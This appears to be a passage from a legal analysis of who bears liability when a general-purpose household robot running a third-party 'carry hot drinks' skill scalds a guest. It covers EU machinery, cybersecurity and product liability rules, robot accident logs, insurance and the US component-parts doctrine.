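The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment law covers them. The recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A robot sold only for housework could reasonably be classed as a household appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. But the EU updated the law to deal with autonomous machines, so it would be odd to exclude a robot that is more autonomous than other household appliances. A platform maker that sells the same model to families, warehouses and care homes will also struggle to argue that it intended the robot for domestic use.

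If the exclusion applies, the safety aims of the radio equipment law cover the robot, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers the risks those aims leave out. The regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks, including the effect of items that are not built into the product but change how it works. A downloaded skill fits this description well. It is less clear whether the skill is itself a product under the regulation, because the definition uses the word "items" and does not mention software. If it is, the two-person firm must analyse the skill's risks before supplying it to consumers, and an online marketplace must act within two working days when an authority orders it to remove a dangerous skill.

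The exclusion would also exempt the robot from the AI requirements that the Commission has to write by 2028. A care home's robot would then have to meet stricter rules than an identical robot in a family kitchen, where nobody has any training.

### The Machinery Regulation and a mug of tea

If a robot is machinery, its manufacturer must begin with a risk assessment. The manufacturer determines how people will use the robot, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe injuries would be. It must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, starting with safe design, then adding protective measures, and finally warning about the risks that remain. A platform maker therefore can't simply tell owners to use cups with lids if it could make the robot hand over drinks more slowly.

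Several requirements in the regulation's Annex III fit the tea case well. The manufacturer must protect people against the ejection of hot material and ensure that the machine doesn't drop anything it is holding. An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Stopping so abruptly that tea spills on the neighbour would create such a risk, so the regulation supports the gentler braking that researchers have tested for robots carrying liquids.

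Other requirements fit a humanoid badly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors, which would make a humanoid fall over. The regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Where the state of the art makes an aim of the regulation unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer can probably use these provisions to justify a robot that stays powered to keep its balance when stopped, though an authority might ask why it sells a robot that is dangerous without power.

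After any stop, a machine may restart only when someone deliberately uses a control made for this purpose, unless it is in automatic mode and restarting by itself creates no danger. The interface Lenovo documents for its Daystar robot lets any skill resume movement after an emergency stop, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

The manufacturer then draws up technical documentation, declares that the robot meets the requirements and attaches the CE marking. It must give consumers the essential safety information on paper. The manufacturer may later have reason to believe that robots it has sold don't meet the requirements, for example after five complaints about spilled tea. It must then correct, withdraw or recall them immediately, and tell the authorities if they present a risk.

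### Can a maker assess skills that nobody has written?

The Machinery Regulation defines a machine as parts joined together "for a specific application". If a machine's behaviour is wholly or partly self-evolving, its control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space, but a general-purpose robot has no single task to define.

According to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer should consider future software developments that it foresees at the time of sale. A platform maker that runs a skill store foresees more skills, but it can't test skills that don't exist yet. It can assess a class of tasks and build the robot to keep skills within that class.

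For example, the maker could assess a robot carrying open drinks at up to 80 degrees to seated adults, with its hand moving no faster than 0.3 metres per second near a person. The platform would enforce the speed limit, and each skill would have to declare its load. Knives, hot oil and lifting people would need their own assessments, and the platform would refuse skills that declared such tasks until the maker had done them. The store would check that the declarations were true. The maker cannot assess every future skill, but it could manage a limited number of hazards this way.

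This approach deals with dangers that people can name in advance, such as scalding, but it doesn't cover all of them. A skill can declare "tidy the table" and then pick up a bread knife, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a complete list of rules against such hazards.

If a skill takes the robot beyond what its maker assessed, installing it may count as a substantial modification, which would make the installer the manufacturer under safety law as well as liability law. The rule exempts private owners but not care homes. A dealer that preinstalls a skill that might affect the robot's compliance takes on all the manufacturer's duties, even if the modification is not substantial.

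The two-person firm has no duties under the Machinery Regulation for an ordinary skill. The closest category is interchangeable equipment, a device that an operator adds to a machine to give it a new function. A skill also adds a function, but the legislators named software in their definition of a safety component but not in their definition of interchangeable equipment, which suggests that interchangeable equipment has to be physical. The firm would have duties if it sold a safety component, such as a separate program that detects when a mug is about to tip and stops the arm.

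### Security and other people's code

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. A platform that lets a badly written skill overwrite its speed limits would break this rule, even if no attacker were involved. The machine must also record changes to its software. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved a chapter of guidance on protection against corruption. A planned standard, EN 50742, covers the same requirement. According to IBF Solutions, it is meant to protect a machine's control functions, especially those for safety, from unauthorised interference, rather than to cover computer security in general.

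The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Industry associations asked for the Machinery Regulation's security rules to be delayed until the Act applies. Nemko, a certification company, says these included groups representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and lifting equipment. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that in April the Commission did not expect a delay, and the July regulation left their start date unchanged.

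Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds other people's components into its product, including free ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it has written. It must also keep a machine-readable list of components and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

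The two-person firm is the manufacturer of the "carry hot drinks" skill, so it will have all these duties for the path planner it took from ROS. The platform maker has the same duties for the software it builds into the robot. It is unclear whether the platform maker has integrated a skill that the owner downloads, so its duty to check components may not cover every skill in its store. A store that distributes the skill commercially will at least have to check that the skill has a CE marking and the required documents.

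Under the Act, an open-source software steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to the development of free software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. The foundation behind ROS probably qualifies. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop, but authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. A lone volunteer is not a legal person in this sense and has none of these duties.

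These duties concern security, so they help against an attacker who raises the arm's speed but not against a developer who set it too high.

### Standards for robots with legs

A harmonised standard is one the Commission has accepted as a way to meet a law's requirements. A manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product complies on the points covered. Such standards exist for chainsaws, but makers of humanoids mostly have to work from the law's general requirements.

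A guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged mobile robots, none of which ISO had published by September. The most relevant chapters of the Commission's guidance are also missing. In November, according to IBF Solutions, the drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions and was still working on the one about autonomous mobile machines.

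Even the basic standard for assessing machine risks, ISO 12100, is in dispute. Its draft revision would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical. France told the European Commission's expert group that this appeared incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. The outcome matters greatly to makers of household robots, because a robot that hands people objects cannot be fenced off from them.

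The first humanoids under the new regulation will reach homes with no specific standard and, in most cases, no outside assessment. The Commission can require outside assessment for a category of machines by adding it to Part A, if the machines present a serious inherent risk and no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements. Humanoids may well meet both conditions.

The Commission would normally rely partly on accident data when deciding whether to require stricter checks. It hired a contractor to analyse accidents with high-risk machines, but the structure of the European Injury Database, which includes accidents outside work, was incompatible with the other data. The study therefore focuses on workplaces, so an injury from a household robot, such as a neighbour's scald, might never appear in those figures.

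### Duties for "carry hot drinks"

The table applies if the robot reaches the market after 20 January 2027, the skill is a trained policy that does not talk, and the store distributes the skill commercially.

| Party | Robot in the owner's home | Same robot in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Platform maker | Assess the risks, including those of foreseeable skills, under the Machinery Regulation or, if the robot is a household appliance, under radio equipment and general product safety law. From December 2027, meet the Cyber Resilience Act. | Assess the risks under the Machinery Regulation, taking account of frail residents and busy staff. The Cyber Resilience Act applies as at home. |
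| Skill developer | Support its staff's AI literacy. Probably analyse the skill's risks under general product safety law. From December 2027, secure the skill and check its components. | The same, but general product safety law applies only if consumers are also likely to use the skill. |
| Store | From December 2027, check the skill's CE marking and documents. Probably remove a dangerous skill when an authority orders it. | Check the CE marking and documents, as at home. |
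| User | The private owner has no duties under the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation. | The care home must support its staff's AI literacy and, as an employer, assess the risks to staff and train them. It takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies the robot. |

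## Proving which part failed and dividing the bill

The neighbour was burned, has losses of 60,000 euros and doesn't know why the mug tipped. Under the European Union directive, a claimant must prove that they suffered damage, that a product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. Hospital records prove the burn. The defect and its link to the burn are harder to prove, because software from at least two companies moved the arm and each company can blame the other.

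What the neighbour has to prove depends on whom they sue and where the skill came from. If it came from the platform maker's own store, the platform maker very probably answers for defects in both the robot and the skill, so the neighbour can win without finding out which of them failed. If the owner sideloaded the skill, the neighbour has to prove a defect in the robot to win against the platform maker. To win against the two-person firm, they have to prove a defect in the skill in either case. After sideloading, a neighbour who can't show which part failed could therefore lose both claims, even though something had clearly gone wrong.

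### What counts as a defect

A court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than this neighbour expected. It takes account of foreseeable carelessness, such as a user losing concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the "carry hot drinks" skill regularly spills from open mugs, a notice recommending lids does not cure the defect.

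A skill that swings a full mug too fast is easy to call defective, since its purpose is to carry full mugs. The robot may also be defective because it failed to guard against such a skill. Under Article 7(2), courts must consider a product's ability to acquire new features after the sale (point (c)) and the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it (point (d)). For a robot sold with a skill store, both points apply to skills. Recital 32 adds that people can legitimately expect a product's software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

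A court would probably compare the robot with what platform makers can do. Speed limits near people are well established, so a robot that lets any skill swing its hand past someone's face at 2 metres per second is probably defective. Recognising that a mug is about to spill is still mostly a research problem, so a robot that can't do it is probably not defective yet. The standard can keep rising as long as the robot receives updates. But an older robot is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, and an update released after the accident to slow the handover does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

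Skills that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. When "greet guests" and "carry hot drinks" both move the right arm, each developer can show that its own skill works correctly alone. The robot is still defective under point (d), because a company that sells a robot for many skills can expect two of them to run at once, and a robot that follows both sets of commands lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Point (d) also applies to the skills, whose developers can expect to share the robot. If the platform lets a skill reserve the arm and the two-person firm did not use that feature, its skill is probably defective too. If the platform has no such feature, it is hard to see what the firm should have done.

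### Getting at the evidence

To obtain evidence under Article 9, the neighbour first has to make the claim plausible, for example with photographs of the burn and the owner's account of what happened. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include the firm's records of its tests with full mugs, or the platform maker's complaints from other owners and the data the robot sent home.

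Most claimants could not interpret raw robot data, so a court can require a company to present it in an accessible form. Recital 42 also covers documents that the company has to compile for the case, such as a list of every command the arm received in the last ten seconds. A company cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrets, but the court can limit who sees them. The companies can also ask for evidence, such as a video on the neighbour's phone.

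The most important evidence may be the data on the robot in the owner's home. The owner is not a defendant in the product liability claim, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The data may be lost if the owner resets the robot, returns it or keeps using it. The neighbour should therefore ask the owner on the same day to switch the robot off and leave it alone.

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Alone, this rule would favour a platform maker that records nothing, since it has nothing to withhold. Recital 46 partly addresses this by extending the presumption to products that lack the means of logging that the law requires. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, kept for five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour,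 it also requires a year's data on the safety system's decisions. Manufacturers keep both records only to show authorities that the machine complies, so a platform maker may argue that an injured person cannot have them. An ordinary skill is not safety software, so neither record has to include what the "carry hot drinks" skill did. The draft of EN 50742, the planned standard on corruption of machinery, also covers logging and the collection of evidence, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

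### When a court presumes the rest

Article 10 gives the neighbour other ways to shift the burden of proof. A court presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm. The Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks, which would help the neighbour if the stop threw the tea, but few such requirements apply to the skill itself.

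A court also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that empties a mug over a guest who has not touched the mug is similar, though less so if the guest was already pulling on the handle. The presumption mainly helps claims against the platform maker, because witnesses can see the robot malfunction but not the skill. If the skill was sideloaded, the platform maker can rebut the presumption by showing that the robot correctly carried out a command within reasonable limits, so it has a good reason to keep detailed logs.

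The broadest presumption applies when the neighbour shows that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, and that a defect or its causal role is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a possible source of this difficulty. The neighbour does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Suppose an expert finds a 60% chance that the skill was defective and a 40% chance that the robot's camera system was at fault. Many European courts normally require a much higher probability than either. Under the presumption, 60% should be enough against the firm, but if the skill was sideloaded, 40% probably is not enough against the platform maker. The directive does not define "likely", so courts may differ. If the skill came from the platform maker's store, the platform maker is liable in both cases, and the division hardly matters to the neighbour.

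Under the directive, a court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule is more useful for software than for goods such as kettles because copies of the same version of a skill are identical. A second scalded guest might therefore rely on the judgment the first one won. The firm would reply that its skill behaves differently on another robot or with another version of the platform. The Commission must set up a public database of final appeal judgments to make earlier cases easier to find.

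### What an expert could prove

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, examined how much an expert could establish even if the companies cooperated fully. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, invented three kinds of accident, in which a cleaning robot hits a pram, a delivery drone hits a child, and a school robot harms a pupil. The school robot is about 1.3 metres tall, has arms, and helps autistic children practise social skills. In one version, it fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits them, breaking their glasses.

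The study lists five possible defendants for the school robot: its manufacturer, the suppliers of its built-in AI modules, the supplier of the teaching software, the company that provides the robots as a service, and the school. The teaching software is the closest equivalent to the "carry hot drinks" skill. According to the study, a claim against the school is unlikely to succeed because the robot was meant to work without a teacher watching. An owner could make much the same argument if the robot was sold as able to serve guests unsupervised.

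An expert could use the logs to check whether the child was on the robot's list of detected objects and what movement the robot chose next. That might establish that the robot failed to detect the child before the blow. It would be much harder to prove that this failure caused the blow and that nothing else, such as unexpected behaviour by the children, contributed. Some robots use a single neural network from camera to motors, so there may be no list to check. In the pram case, the manufacturer could also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light.

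Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should ease the burden on victims, and the directive adopted two years later eases it for product claims. They studied hypothetical accidents, so they identify where proof could fail but not how often it does.

### What robot logs can separate

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate. The paper proposes giving robots something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

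*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder. The recorder receives data from the robot but cannot influence the robot's behaviour, and it overwrites its oldest records when full. Each record of the robot's operation must include the time and a checksum, but nearly everything that would help the neighbour is optional. The draft has no dedicated field for the name of the skill that sent a command, although manufacturers can define their own fields.

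| What the court wants to know | Data needed | In the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Did the arm do what the software told it to do? | Commanded and actual joint positions | Optional |
| Was the neighbour's hand where the robot's software placed it? | Camera images and the estimated position of the hand | Images optional, no dedicated field for the estimate |
| Which skill sent the command? | A label on every command | No dedicated field |
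| Did the safety layer change the command? | The command before and after the layer | No separate fields |
| Would gentler braking have kept the tea in the mug? | A reconstruction with the same mug and fill level | No log can settle this |

Robots also record data in different formats. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a recorder built on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Because robotics has no standard protocol, the recorder has to convert each robot's messages into a common form. Witness accounts can usefully supplement the logs. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a wearable robot, in which volunteers acting as investigators interviewed the injured person and the bystanders and compared their accounts with the recorder's data. The owner may remember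 that the neighbour reached out early, which a camera pointed at the mug could miss.

Engineers can often agree on which stage of a task failed. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated household tasks, of which 81 failed, and traced each failure to the earliest error that the robot did not recover from. That error was in planning in 21% of failures, in walking or driving to a suitable position in 26%, and in handling objects in 53%. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 randomly sampled failures. But they knew exactly where every object was from the simulator's records, which nobody has for a real living room. A court may also refuse to assign liability by the earliest error alone. If the platform stopped the robot too far from the sofa and the skill then stretched the arm until the mug tipped, a court could reasonably hold both companies liable.

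More basically, a record of commands may not show which command moved the machine. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) constructed pairs of simulated accidents with identical command records. In one accident, either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, while in the other, the second command never took effect. Anyone who reads only the commands must explain both accidents the same way, and so gets one of them wrong. If the log shows commands from both "greet guests" and "carry hot drinks", the neighbour also needs a record of how the arm actually moved.

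In Du and Chen's system, each program signs its commands so that no company can secretly rewrite the record. The system then reruns the incident without the suspected cause. It identified every cause in their benchmark, but they designed the benchmark themselves. It also assumes that all influence passes through the recorded messages, which would be false if a skill slowed the camera down for the other programs.

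Courts should be careful about asking a language model to read the log instead. Du and Chen gave language models accidents for which nobody was to blame and offered "NONE" as an answer, and the models blamed someone every time. These were 2024 models, so current ones may do better. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each accident the same and changed only the legal duties that applied, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases.

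If the firm updated its skill the night before the accident, the timing is suspicious but proves little. *CARE* (2026), a paper about customer-service software, makes the same point about recent changes and recommends replaying a failure while varying the model, the skill and the tools separately. An expert could run a similar test with cold water, trying the old and new skill on the old and new versions of the platform. If water spills only when both are new, neither update caused the accident alone. The paper labels failures that replay cannot explain "unknown", and an expert will sometimes have to do the same.

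Better investigations may not always help the neighbour's claim. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out that aviation separates safety investigations from liability so that people speak openly, and restricts how evidence from major investigations can be used in lawsuits. If a similar body investigated robot accidents, the law could protect the interviews but leave the robot's data available to courts. Otherwise the neighbour might be unable to use the best account of the accident.

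### The developer's defences

The two-person firm can defend itself under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is attributable to the robot's design or to the platform maker's instructions. Suppose the developer guide requires every handover to be made at 0.5 metres per second, which is too fast for a full mug, and the firm followed it. The firm should escape liability, leaving the platform maker to pay. If the guide set 0.5 metres per second only as a maximum, the firm chose that speed itself and the defence should fail. Emails in which the firm asked for a slower handover and the platform maker refused would greatly help the firm's defence.

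The wording of this defence limits it to the maker of a component that was integrated into the product within the manufacturer's control. A skill is usually also a product in its own right, so the neighbour might sue the firm as the maker of a defective product and argue that the defence does not apply. A court would probably reject this argument for a skill from the platform maker's store, since accepting it would deny the defence to nearly all software makers. The wording favours the neighbour if the skill was sideloaded, although the firm can still argue that the robot was defective and the skill was not.

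A learned policy may fail in a situation that no reasonable test would have covered. Article 11(1)(e) exempts a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but careful testing alone is no defence. A small firm's ignorance does not count, so a defect that shows up after 3,000 handovers was discoverable even if the firm could not afford the tests. It is also well known in the field that learned policies fail in unfamiliar situations, and recital 32 keeps a manufacturer liable for harm from unexpected behaviour that its design made possible. The defence will therefore rarely succeed for robot skills. Member states can exclude it for certain products, and those that already exclude it more widely, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December.

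### Who pays first and who pays in the end

Suppose the robot played a voice message asking the neighbour to wait, but the neighbour grabbed the mug while the arm was still moving. The court finds the neighbour 20% at fault and reduces the compensation from 60,000 to 48,000 euros. If the platform maker and the firm are both liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the neighbour can collect all 48,000 euros from the platform maker without claiming against the firm.

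Under Article 13, a company owes the injured person just as much when a third party helped to cause the damage. So the platform maker still owes the neighbour 48,000 euros even if the owner ignored the notice about lids or failed to install a safety update, though national law may let the company recover part of that from the owner. If the tea had scalded the owner instead, the same failure could have reduced the owner's claim.

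The neighbour may not keep all the money, because a health insurer that has paid for the treatment can take over that part of the claim. The insurer's involvement may help, since insurers have lawyers and see many similar accidents. A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Each product also has its own ten-year limit from the day it reached the market, so a claim over an old robot can expire while one over a newer skill is still possible.

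After paying, the platform maker can seek recourse from the firm, but national law determines the shares. Which part failed starts to matter at this stage. If a court assigns 70% to the platform maker for its weak safety layer and 30% to the firm for its fast skill, the firm owes the platform maker 14,400 euros, and the platform maker bears the remaining 33,600. But an expert investigation of a robot's software could easily cost more than 14,400 euros, so companies have good reason to agree on the split by contract beforehand.

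### The small firm's waiver

Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that integrates a small firm's software into its product cannot recover anything from the firm if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when the software reached the market, which means fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. Partner and linked companies count toward these limits, so a tiny developer that a large robot maker controls may be too big to qualify.

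With a valid waiver, the platform maker bears the whole 48,000 euros. The waiver costs the maker less than 14,400 euros, because the right to collect that sum from a firm with no money is worth very little. In exchange, the maker may attract developers who would otherwise be afraid to publish a skill for hot drinks.

It is unclear whether a platform maker "integrates" a skill that the owner downloads from the maker's store. The directive's definition of control lists integration, interconnection and supply separately, but the waiver rule mentions only integration. On a strict reading, the waiver covers a skill preinstalled at the factory but not one the owner adds later. But the platform maker's software installs the downloaded skill and connects it to the arm. Recital 54 justifies the waiver on the ground that the manufacturer is liable for the whole product anyway, and this is very probably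 also true when the skill comes from the store. A reading that includes downloaded skills therefore fits the waiver's purpose better.

Even on the strict reading, a waiver for a store skill may be valid, since national contract law usually lets companies give up claims against each other. But Article 12(2) removes only the platform maker's claim against the firm. If the neighbour sues the firm first and the firm pays 48,000 euros, it can recover the platform maker's share of 33,600 but may have to bear its own share of 14,400. To avoid this, the firm needs terms in which the platform maker promises to cover such claims.

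### What developers actually sign

Standard terms tend to shift the cost in the opposite direction through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Apple's developer agreement requires developers to indemnify Apple against users' claims about their apps, as far as the law permits. Under the same agreement, Apple's software is not intended for apps whose errors could lead to death or injury, and developers who use it for such an app must cover Apple's losses. A clause like this would apply to nearly every useful skill for a humanoid. If a robot store copied these terms, the two-person firm would owe 48,000 euros instead of 14,400, unless national law on unfair terms protected it.

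Robot makers' terms also deal with damage to the robot. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* lists damage from compatibility problems with third-party products among what appear to be warranty exclusions, and mentions users who run their own programs in developer mode. Such exclusions can determine who pays to repair a robot's broken arm, but not who pays for a person's burn injury.

None of these terms can reduce what the neighbour receives, because Article 15 forbids any contract or national law from excluding or limiting liability to the injured person under the directive. Unitree's disclaimer for its robot dogs treats anyone who uses the product as having accepted its terms. Even if a guest who asks a robot for tea counts as a user, the guest can still claim under the directive.

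The table uses the same 70 to 30 split for the first four rows and assumes that the neighbour collects from the platform maker. In the last row, only the skill is defective.

| Situation | Neighbour receives | Platform maker bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store skill, no special agreement, both can pay | 48,000 euros | 33,600 euros | 14,400 euros |
| Store skill, valid waiver | 48,000 euros | 48,000 euros | 0 |
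| Store skill, developer insolvent | 48,000 euros | 48,000 euros | 0 |
| Store skill, full indemnity from a developer that can pay | 48,000 euros | 0 | 48,000 euros |
| Sideloaded skill, developer insolvent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Insurance

Insurance could turn the zero in the last row into 48,000 euros, but the directive does not require anyone to have it. The directive also forbids national ceilings on liability, which makes the worst case harder for an insurer to price. A two-person firm should check the type of policy as well as the sum insured. Policies for software companies often cover clients' financial losses but exclude bodily injury, while general business policies may cover injury but exclude faulty software.

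The cost can be manageable if many people share it. If 10,000 households used the skill and it caused one accident like the neighbour's each year, the compensation would come to 4.80 euros per household before the insurer's expenses. A subscription could cover that, but a one-time price of 5 euros could not. These numbers are invented, and insurers also lack real ones because there is hardly any accident history to calculate a premium from. A store could buy one policy for all its developers and charge them more for skills that involve heat or blades. The higher charge would also discourage firms from publishing such skills untested.

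The owner may already have private liability insurance, which is common in countries such as Germany. It usually covers careless harm to visitors, but the policy may have been written without robots in mind. The Commission has to report by 9 December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

### When both companies are abroad

If the robot maker is in Shenzhen and the skill developer in Toronto, the neighbour can still claim from the robot's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the neighbour can claim from a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch for a product it doesn't own. Postal and parcel services are exempt.

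An importer in Hamburg that pays 48,000 euros can try to recover the money from the manufacturer and the developer, but may have to do so in China and Canada. A waiver between the two does not bind the importer unless the importer agreed to it. Importers should therefore ask the robot maker for an indemnity and a say in which skills its store accepts.

The hardest case is a robot that the owner ordered directly from a foreign factory. A private buyer is not an importer under the directive, because they do not place the robot on the market. EU product safety law normally requires a responsible company in the EU for machinery and radio equipment, but some sellers ignore this rule. The neighbour could then win in court at home and still struggle to collect the money abroad.

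### Claims based on fault

The neighbour still has to rely on negligence law to claim against people the directive does not cover, such as the owner, the hobbyist who shared a free skill, and a care home that only uses the robot. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to these claims, so the neighbour may have to prove carelessness without access to the code or the logs.

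The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, it would also have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

The proposal would have done little for the neighbour. "Carry hot drinks" is probably not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. For AI that is not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove, and it would rarely have applied to a private owner. The neighbour would still have had to prove carelessness. The presumption might have helped against a hobbyist who never tested the skill with a full mug, by making it easier to link the missing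 test to the spill.

The European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, the group's vice-president, Alex Agius Saliba, calls the withdrawal a mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

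For robot skills, both arguments miss part of the problem. The product liability directive already treats a commercial skill much like the charger. The AI Act can lead to fines but does not compensate the neighbour. The Socialist MEP Brando Benifei has made the same objection, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). The remaining gap concerns mainly free skills and careless users. Much of the current pressure for new rules comes instead from AI agents that cause harm during testing, before any product is on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several MEPs see such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

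Soares reports that liability requirements also have support on the right from Axel Voss, a German conservative, who called for them as part of an international inspection regime. Parliament cannot propose a directive itself, so any revival depends on the Commission. Jozef Síkela, who represented the Commission in the debate, said it had supported the original proposal but national governments were very reluctant to take it forward.

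## American law and the argument for shielding open platforms

The United States has no national product liability law like the EU directive. State courts and legislatures make most of the rules, so the same scald can lead to different results in Florida and in Texas. The neighbour's lack of a contract with anyone matters little, though. When Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1976, every other state that had faced the question had already done so.

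The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Many state courts follow them, but a Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it. One section of the Restatement on product liability could protect a company whose robot runs other people's skills.

### A sound part in an unsafe machine

In 1996, a press in a Memphis microwave-oven factory crushed the hand of McArthur Davis as he was removing scrap metal from the machine. According to *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee in 2001, the production line had six Komatsu presses, and robots moved the parts between them. Each press had a light curtain that stopped the line when something blocked its beam. At the last press, an unloading robot stood in the beam, so the line could run only with that curtain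 switched off. Another company, Orii, had drawn up the layout to the factory owner's specifications.

Davis settled with Orii and sued Komatsu. A federal court found that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory. The federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law protects a company whose sound part ends up in someone else's dangerous machine. The Tennessee court said it does, as every other court that had considered the question had said, and adopted section 5 of the Restatement.

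Under section 5, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration created the defect that caused the harm. Helping to adapt the product to the component can count as substantial participation, but technical advice alone does not. Without this limit, suppliers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no role in designing. California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, follows the same rule.

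To be treated like Komatsu, a platform maker could argue that its robot is a sound general-purpose part and that the "carry hot drinks" skill turned it into a dangerous tea server. Publishing a development kit and answering developers' questions looks like technical advice, while paying for a skill, adjusting the robot to suit it and testing the two together looks like substantial participation. A store that tests and installs every skill is probably closer to substantial participation than to technical advice.

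The comparison with Komatsu also has a more basic weakness. The Restatement justifies its rule partly by pointing to the business that is already responsible for the finished product. The factory owner and Orii had planned the whole line in Memphis, whereas a robot's owner adds a skill at home by tapping a button. A court might therefore treat the robot as the finished product and the skill as the component. Section 5 would then not help the platform maker, but it could help the two-person firm, for example if its skill spilled tea only because the platform ran "greet guests" at the same time.

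It is also unclear when a component is defective because it lacks a safety feature. In an earlier case under Tennessee law, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The court held that the furnace was not defective merely because it failed to protect him from a pit the factory had created. A platform maker could make the same argument about a robot that fails to protect people from a bad skill. But a speed limit for the arm is part of the robot, whereas the pit was outside the furnace. Fischer (2002), a law professor, wrote that the cases on when suppliers are responsible for safety features "often appear confused and contradictory" on the surface.

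### Misusing a robot that has no set use

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the owner misused or altered the product in a way they could not have foreseen. In *Open Robotics*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2011) describes Roomba owners who dressed the robot vacuum as a frog and used it to re-enact Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road. If a car had swerved and hit someone, Roomba's maker could have argued that a vacuum cleaner is not meant to be used this way. The maker of a general-purpose robot can hardly argue this, because the robot has no set use and the maker invites people to add to it.

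The maker also gets little protection from not having known about a particular skill. As Calo points out, a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, only the general kind of accident. A company that sells a robot for fetching and carrying can foresee that the robot will spill something hot.

### Does Section 230 protect a robot store?

American websites have a broader defence than hosts have in the EU. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Unlike an EU host, the service normally keeps this protection even after it learns of a problem with the information.

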